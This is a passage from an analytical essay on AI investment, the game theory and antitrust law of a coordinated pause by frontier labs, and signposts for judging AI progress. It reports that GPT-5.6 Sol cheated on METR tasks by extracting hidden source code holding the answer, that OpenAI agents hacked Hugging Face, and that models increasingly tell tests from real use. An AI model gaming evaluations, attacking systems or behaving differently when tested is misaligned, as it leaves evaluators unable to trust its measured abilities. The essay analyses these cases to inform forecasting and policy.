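| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft made its small cut in October because other firms delivered capacity late, not out of caution. Quiroz-Gutierrez includes as much as another $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes xAI, bringing the total to as much as $828 billion. The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had $62 billion left after capital spending over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon and Google expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Google has already committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

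The figures would look the same whether each company was building because it expected the others to or because it had customers waiting. Amazon says that its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would justify a lot of building even without rivals. Much of the capacity will also run ordinary business software or existing AI models. The figures do show that the companies are making the same bet at the same time, and that a plateau would leave them all with idle machines at once, but we can't tell from them whether any company would prefer a joint slowdown.

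### The argument over pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together. The essay followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Companies would prove they were complying by giving outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops in their offices, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. Amodei also wrote that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method, because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The essay thus treats the race much as the table does, with each company better off holding back only if the others do.

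David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, replied that the two companies could simply go ahead and hold back. Quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, that they face lawsuits if their products enable a damaging attack, and that customers want predictable models anyway. In the table's terms, he thinks building is worth less than Amodei supposes. He could be right. If the expected payoff from building were 1 lower in both regimes, holding back would be the better choice at 70% whatever the rival did.

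Without that cost, one company's restraint achieves little. At 70%, a company that stops while its rival continues loses only 0.2, but the rival's expected payoff rises from 2.4 to 5.8. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a similar view from Anthropic, that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is". In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company stopped. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

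Other critics accept the danger but distrust the people proposing the remedy. Dave Karpf agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and rejects letting the industry regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would burden new companies far more than established ones. Townhall makes a similar point about audits, which large companies can easily afford, and prefers legal liability because it grows with the harm a product does. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

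These objections are serious because a safety agreement and a cartel look alike from the outside. But they work better as arguments about who should write and enforce the rules than as arguments against having rules. For instance, charging companies for audits in proportion to their revenue would answer the complaint about start-ups, though not the doubts about the evaluators. Sacks says that METR, which Amodei names as a suitable evaluator, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

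### What makes an agreement hold

At 70%, a company that breaks a joint pause expects 5.8 instead of 5, so a penalty of more than 0.8 would deter it if cheating were always discovered. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 1.6, and if they caught one in ten, it would have to exceed 8. Good inspection and heavy penalties can partly replace each other, but neither works alone. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this criticism of Amodei's plan, pointing out that banking supervisors matter only because serious government penalties back them up. Embedded evaluators could discover a breach, but somebody else would have to penalize it.

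The threat of retaliation can deter cheating as a penalty would if the companies expect to face the same choice many times. If one breach ends all cooperation, a company that cheats gains 0.8 once and then loses 2.6 in every later round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below about 24%. But an AI company might hope that a short lead would let its systems improve themselves and put it permanently ahead of its rival. If building alone under acceleration were worth 20 instead of 7, the pause would hold only if the chance of another round were at least 79%. Agreements that rely on retaliation are therefore weakest in the situation that worries Amodei most.

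A workable pause also needs clear terms for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, a requirement Felstead takes from Anthropic. One design, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they meet specified safety standards.

American law makes this harder. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without asking about the reasons. Felstead warns that a court could see a pause this way, and that the features that would make it effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, are also the evidence of an illegal agreement. Courts may not accept safety as an excuse. When an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive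 bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition, the Supreme Court rejected the defence. In an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation.

Sacks told the companies both to stop asking for an exemption and to "agree not to build" superintelligence. Felstead thinks a company's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such an agreement. Support from a presidential adviser wouldn't bind the courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, which Felstead considers easier to defend but still risky. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds, because obeying a law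 isn't a conspiracy, but he sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

Even a lawful agreement to pause has to include the companies that could catch up. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global pause, and Townhall puts the best open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose their lead in about four months if they paused alone, and each would then have the same reason to build that it had before the pause.

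## How can one tell which future is arriving, and when should the plan change?

If the leading AI companies paused together, outsiders would see no new models and might conclude that progress had stalled. Anyone whose plans depend on the pace of AI progress needs a way to tell a deliberate pause from a real stall. A signpost is an observable measure chosen in advance as evidence of whether progress is stalling, continuing or accelerating, and a trigger is the signpost value at which the plan changes. Writing both down beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome figure or panic over a dramatic one.

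### Watching what a plan depends on

Assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army, starts by listing the assumptions a plan depends on. Planners then identify those that could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime and would make the plan fail if they did. For each one, they choose signposts, which are signs that the assumption is failing, then look for ways to keep it true and to prepare for its failure.

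The accountancy firm with the long lease lost money only if clients adopted AI quickly and the law stopped requiring a human accountant's signature, so its best signpost is a bill to abolish that requirement. A new AI model matters much less. The firm could lobby against the bill and use the lease's break clause if lobbying fails. The trigger for using the clause might be the bill's first successful vote, as long as the remaining stages take longer than the lease's notice period.

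Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method from Dutch water planning, helps planners decide when to change a plan. They treat each measure as adequate only until conditions reach some limit, map out what could replace it, and start the replacement early enough to finish before that limit is reached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker's skill keeps its value until AI can reliably do 40-hour tasks in her field, and that she needs a year to retrain. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so she has to start when AI reaches 5 hours. If it doubles every seven months, she can wait until AI reaches about 12 hours. She therefore has to track how fast AI is improving as well as what it can already do.

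The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the trigger for a change of plan to suit the decision. It would base safety measures on what AI can do, and workforce policy on observed effects such as job displacement. Waiting for observed effects suits a government that can start paying benefits within months, but a student choosing a four-year course can't wait for displacement to appear in the statistics.

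### From a signal to a decision

Take the usual invented probabilities of 20% for a plateau, 50% for steady progress and 30% for acceleration. Suppose a certain signal has a 5% chance of appearing in a plateau, 20% under steady progress and 60% under acceleration. Bayes' rule multiplies each regime's probability by the chance of the signal there, then divides by the total:

*P*(regime | signal) = *P*(regime) × *P*(signal | regime) ÷ *P*(signal)

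| | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of the signal | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| The two multiplied | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| If the signal appears | 3.4% | 34.5% | 62.1% |
| If it doesn't | 26.8% | 56.3% | 16.9% |

The products add up to 29%, so the probability of acceleration after the signal is 18 ÷ 29, or 62%. If changing course always loses 2 points but saves 5 under acceleration, it is worthwhile when 5*a* is more than 2, where *a* is the probability of acceleration. That means changing course once the probability exceeds 40%. Changing immediately would lose half a point on average, while changing after the signal would gain 1.1. If the signal does not appear, the probability of acceleration falls by nearly half.

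A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise the probability to 84%. But twenty newspaper articles about one study count as one signal, so the probability should stay at 62%.

### Task length

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes in half its attempts, is the best-known signpost. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that it doubled every seven months, whereas Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. A doubling time that kept shrinking would be good evidence of acceleration, but the doubling time has become hard to measure. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours was the longest that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

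To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how the estimate becomes less certain when too few tasks are beyond the model. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. Lee concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration was real.

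Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the testers scored its cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A worker who planned to retrain once the horizon reached 40 hours could have used this test to justify either retraining or staying put.

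Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores the tasks, that they involve no other people or agents, and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also objects to the small, biased sample of programmers whose times set the scale. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is no guide to reliability. These are strong objections to treating "16 hours" as a description of what AI can do in an office. They matter less when the measure serves as a signpost, since an unrealistic test can still register a change of pace if its faults stay the same. Cheating is a bigger problem for that use because it varies from model to model.

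*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November revision of its tests, which now include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, exponential progress continued on some capabilities, but models did worse at judgement than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A manager should probably pay more attention to those results than to the headline number, because her own job is largely judgement.

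Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many tests into one score, which can keep rising after models master any one of them. It has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

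The writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each rise of about five index points has corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. On that basis, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. That difference is too small to count as acceleration, which would look more like 28 points a year. The index depends on tests with clear answers, so it could rise quickly while AI's judgement improved slowly.

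### How fast AI speeds up its own development

The most direct sign of acceleration is AI's effect on AI research, and Anthropic has published a trigger for it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the trigger requires that Anthropic's models be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation plausibly be the reason.

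In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Six weeks later, after eleven weeks of work inside the company, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

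The main estimate is less precise than "twice as fast" suggests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4.

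For most people's plans, 1.4 is the more relevant figure. A company that is catching up can double its own pace while the best AI in the world improves no faster than before, and Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. But 1.4 could be too low if other companies also had stronger unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, fits the Anthropic data with a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

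The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both could be partly right, because money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments.

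Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped others develop AI faster. That is a reasonable motive, but Anthropic also has an interest in how the public interprets its trigger.

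*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier example. In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. When an estimate is that close to a threshold, whoever rounds it largely decides whether it triggers a warning.

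Staff surveys are a poorer signpost. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

Cotra gives a reason not to dismiss the figure of 12 entirely. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so doubling the overall pace might require methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up, which raises her estimate to about ten. The argument relies on a very simple model and assumes the doubling it would help to confirm.

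OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. iXBT notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved.

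Naam reads the same company's data as evidence against imminent acceleration. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas extrapolating from the index would give tasks 33 and 41 times as long. His figure is compatible with OpenAI's, since an agent can succeed at 80% of quarter-hour tasks and 46% of three-hour ones, but task lengths are comparable only at the same success rate. One trigger that Sarma and his colleagues suggest is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, and 46% success on short tasks that people chose to delegate falls far short of that.

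How much the METR study should change someone's mind depends mostly on how often they think steady progress would produce a report like it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people each start with a 30% chance of acceleration. If the first gave such a report a 5% chance of appearing if progress stalled, 20% if it continued steadily and 60% if it accelerated, they would now put acceleration at 62%. The second, a sceptic, might think that such reports would often appear under steady progress too, because tests overstate AI's abilities and companies catch up with one another. If the sceptic's chances were 10%, 50% and 60%, their estimate for acceleration would rise only to 40%, exactly the trigger in the example.

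### When nothing seems to be happening

A test that models have nearly mastered can't measure further progress, so scores level off whether AI progress is stalling, continuing or accelerating. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years. Flat scores are stronger evidence of a stall when the test still contains many problems that models can't solve.

Release dates can mislead in the same way. thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace, whereas the unreleased models make the acceleration visible. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. If a company improved steadily by 14 index points a year but released nothing for six months, its public record would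 show no progress and then a jump of 7 points. That would look like a plateau followed by acceleration, although the pace never changed.

Suppose the chance of going six months without a new public record is 90% in a plateau, 20% under steady progress and 10% under acceleration. Such a gap would raise the probability of a plateau from 20% to 58%. If companies often hold models back for safety reasons, the chance of a gap might be 50% under steady progress and 40% under acceleration, and the probability of a plateau would rise only to 33%. Before concluding that progress has stalled, it is worth checking whether outside evaluators have seen stronger models that the public can't use.

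A measure can also miss progress if it tracks only one source of improvement. OpenAI has proposed that companies track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar text after its first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that perplexity hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, on Lee's figures, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, largely because developers trained models further and taught them to reason. Someone watching only perplexity would have spent those years expecting AI progress to level off. Perplexity has since improved a lot, although Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its graph may come from the way OpenAI measured it.

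AI systems may themselves cause tests to underestimate their capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

### Revenue and jobs

Revenue is harder to fake than test scores, and it shows whether customers find AI useful. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's growth sped up.

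A rise like that can happen without growth accelerating at either company. Suppose one has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Sales can also slow because a company has run out of capacity, as may have happened to Anthropic in the third quarter. Revenue is therefore most useful for judging adoption, and is a poor guide to whether capability progress has slowed while firms are still finding new uses for existing systems.

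Employment figures arrive even later. The American payroll data end in June 2026, and researchers still disagree about what caused the gap among young workers. But for a worker deciding whether to leave an occupation, the cause matters less than whether the jobs still exist.

### A few signposts for each plan

Most people need two or three signposts, and the best ones usually relate more directly to their own plans than METR's graph does. The values here are judgements, and each person should adjust them according to how much they would lose by changing plans.

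| Who | What to watch | When to act | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | How many of ten recent tasks AI does well enough to use unchanged | Six or more in two tests running: start a short course or plan B | March, June, September, December |
| Worker | Openings and pay at her level, compared with other fields | Two relative falls in a row: apply elsewhere while still employed | June, December |
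| Saver | Share of savings in AI shares | More than 10 points from its target: restore it | January |
| Saver | How far her wages depend on AI progress | A new job or a partner's new job: reset the target | January, and at any job change |
| Organisation | Its own tests, run on the latest models | AI passes work that the firm was about to hire for: delay the permanent posts | Every quarter |
| Organisation | The law or customer habit that its income depends on | A formal proposal to change it: use the exit it has paid for | Every quarter, and three months before each contract deadline |

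Workers and organisations can also track one general indicator, an outside evaluator's estimate of the pace of AI progress across all developers. If the pace exceeds 1.5 times the earlier rate in two successive reports, they could stop making new commitments that take more than three years to pay back. The METR study's figure of 1.4 is just below that threshold. If two reviews show no progress on tests that still have room for improvement, including tests of unreleased models, that would be a reason to reconsider longer training.

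Savers have less to gain from watching AI news, because share prices react to a public report before most savers have read it. It is easier for them to manage how much of their savings is in AI shares. If a saver put 30% of her savings in AI shares and their price doubled, they would make up 46% of her savings, and a crash would hurt her much more than she had planned for. Selling some would restore her original hedge, though she may need a different one if her job has changed.

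### False alarms and late ones

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. Workers face the same problem on a smaller scale.

If AI can really do 30% of the worker's tasks, it will still score six or more on her ten-task test about one time in twenty, by luck. If she tests every quarter for five years and acts on the first score that high, she has a 62% chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for two high scores in a row cuts that chance to about 4% but delays her response by three months. If the true share rises to 70%, two tests in a row will both reach six about 72% of the time.

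Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on what a change of plan costs. The signal in the first example appears in 60% of accelerations and about 16% of other cases. Suppose a more sensitive signal appears in 90% of accelerations and 40% of other cases, so that about half of its warnings are false. If changing course costs 2 and saves 5 when AI progress accelerates, the first signal is slightly better, with an average gain of 0.32 against 0.25. If changing course costs only 1, the sensitive signal is better, with an average gain of 0.80 against 0.61. A signal whose warnings are false about half the time can therefore justify a cheap step, such as a weekend course, but is a bad reason for an expensive one, such as selling a house.

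A late signal is less valuable because acting on it brings less benefit. If changing course still costs 2 but saves only 3 by the time the signal appears, the probability needed to justify the change rises from 40% to 67%, so a signal that raises the probability to 62% is no longer enough. If Ord's warning about waiting for the experts is right, a trigger that requires them to agree will come too late.

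Sarma and his colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. Quarterly reviews are a reasonable compromise for someone whose first step takes a few months, but a government or an AI company may need weekly figures. Each review should also check whether the signposts still work. For example, a trigger of 40 hours on METR's old tests became useless once those tests could no longer measure beyond 16 hours.
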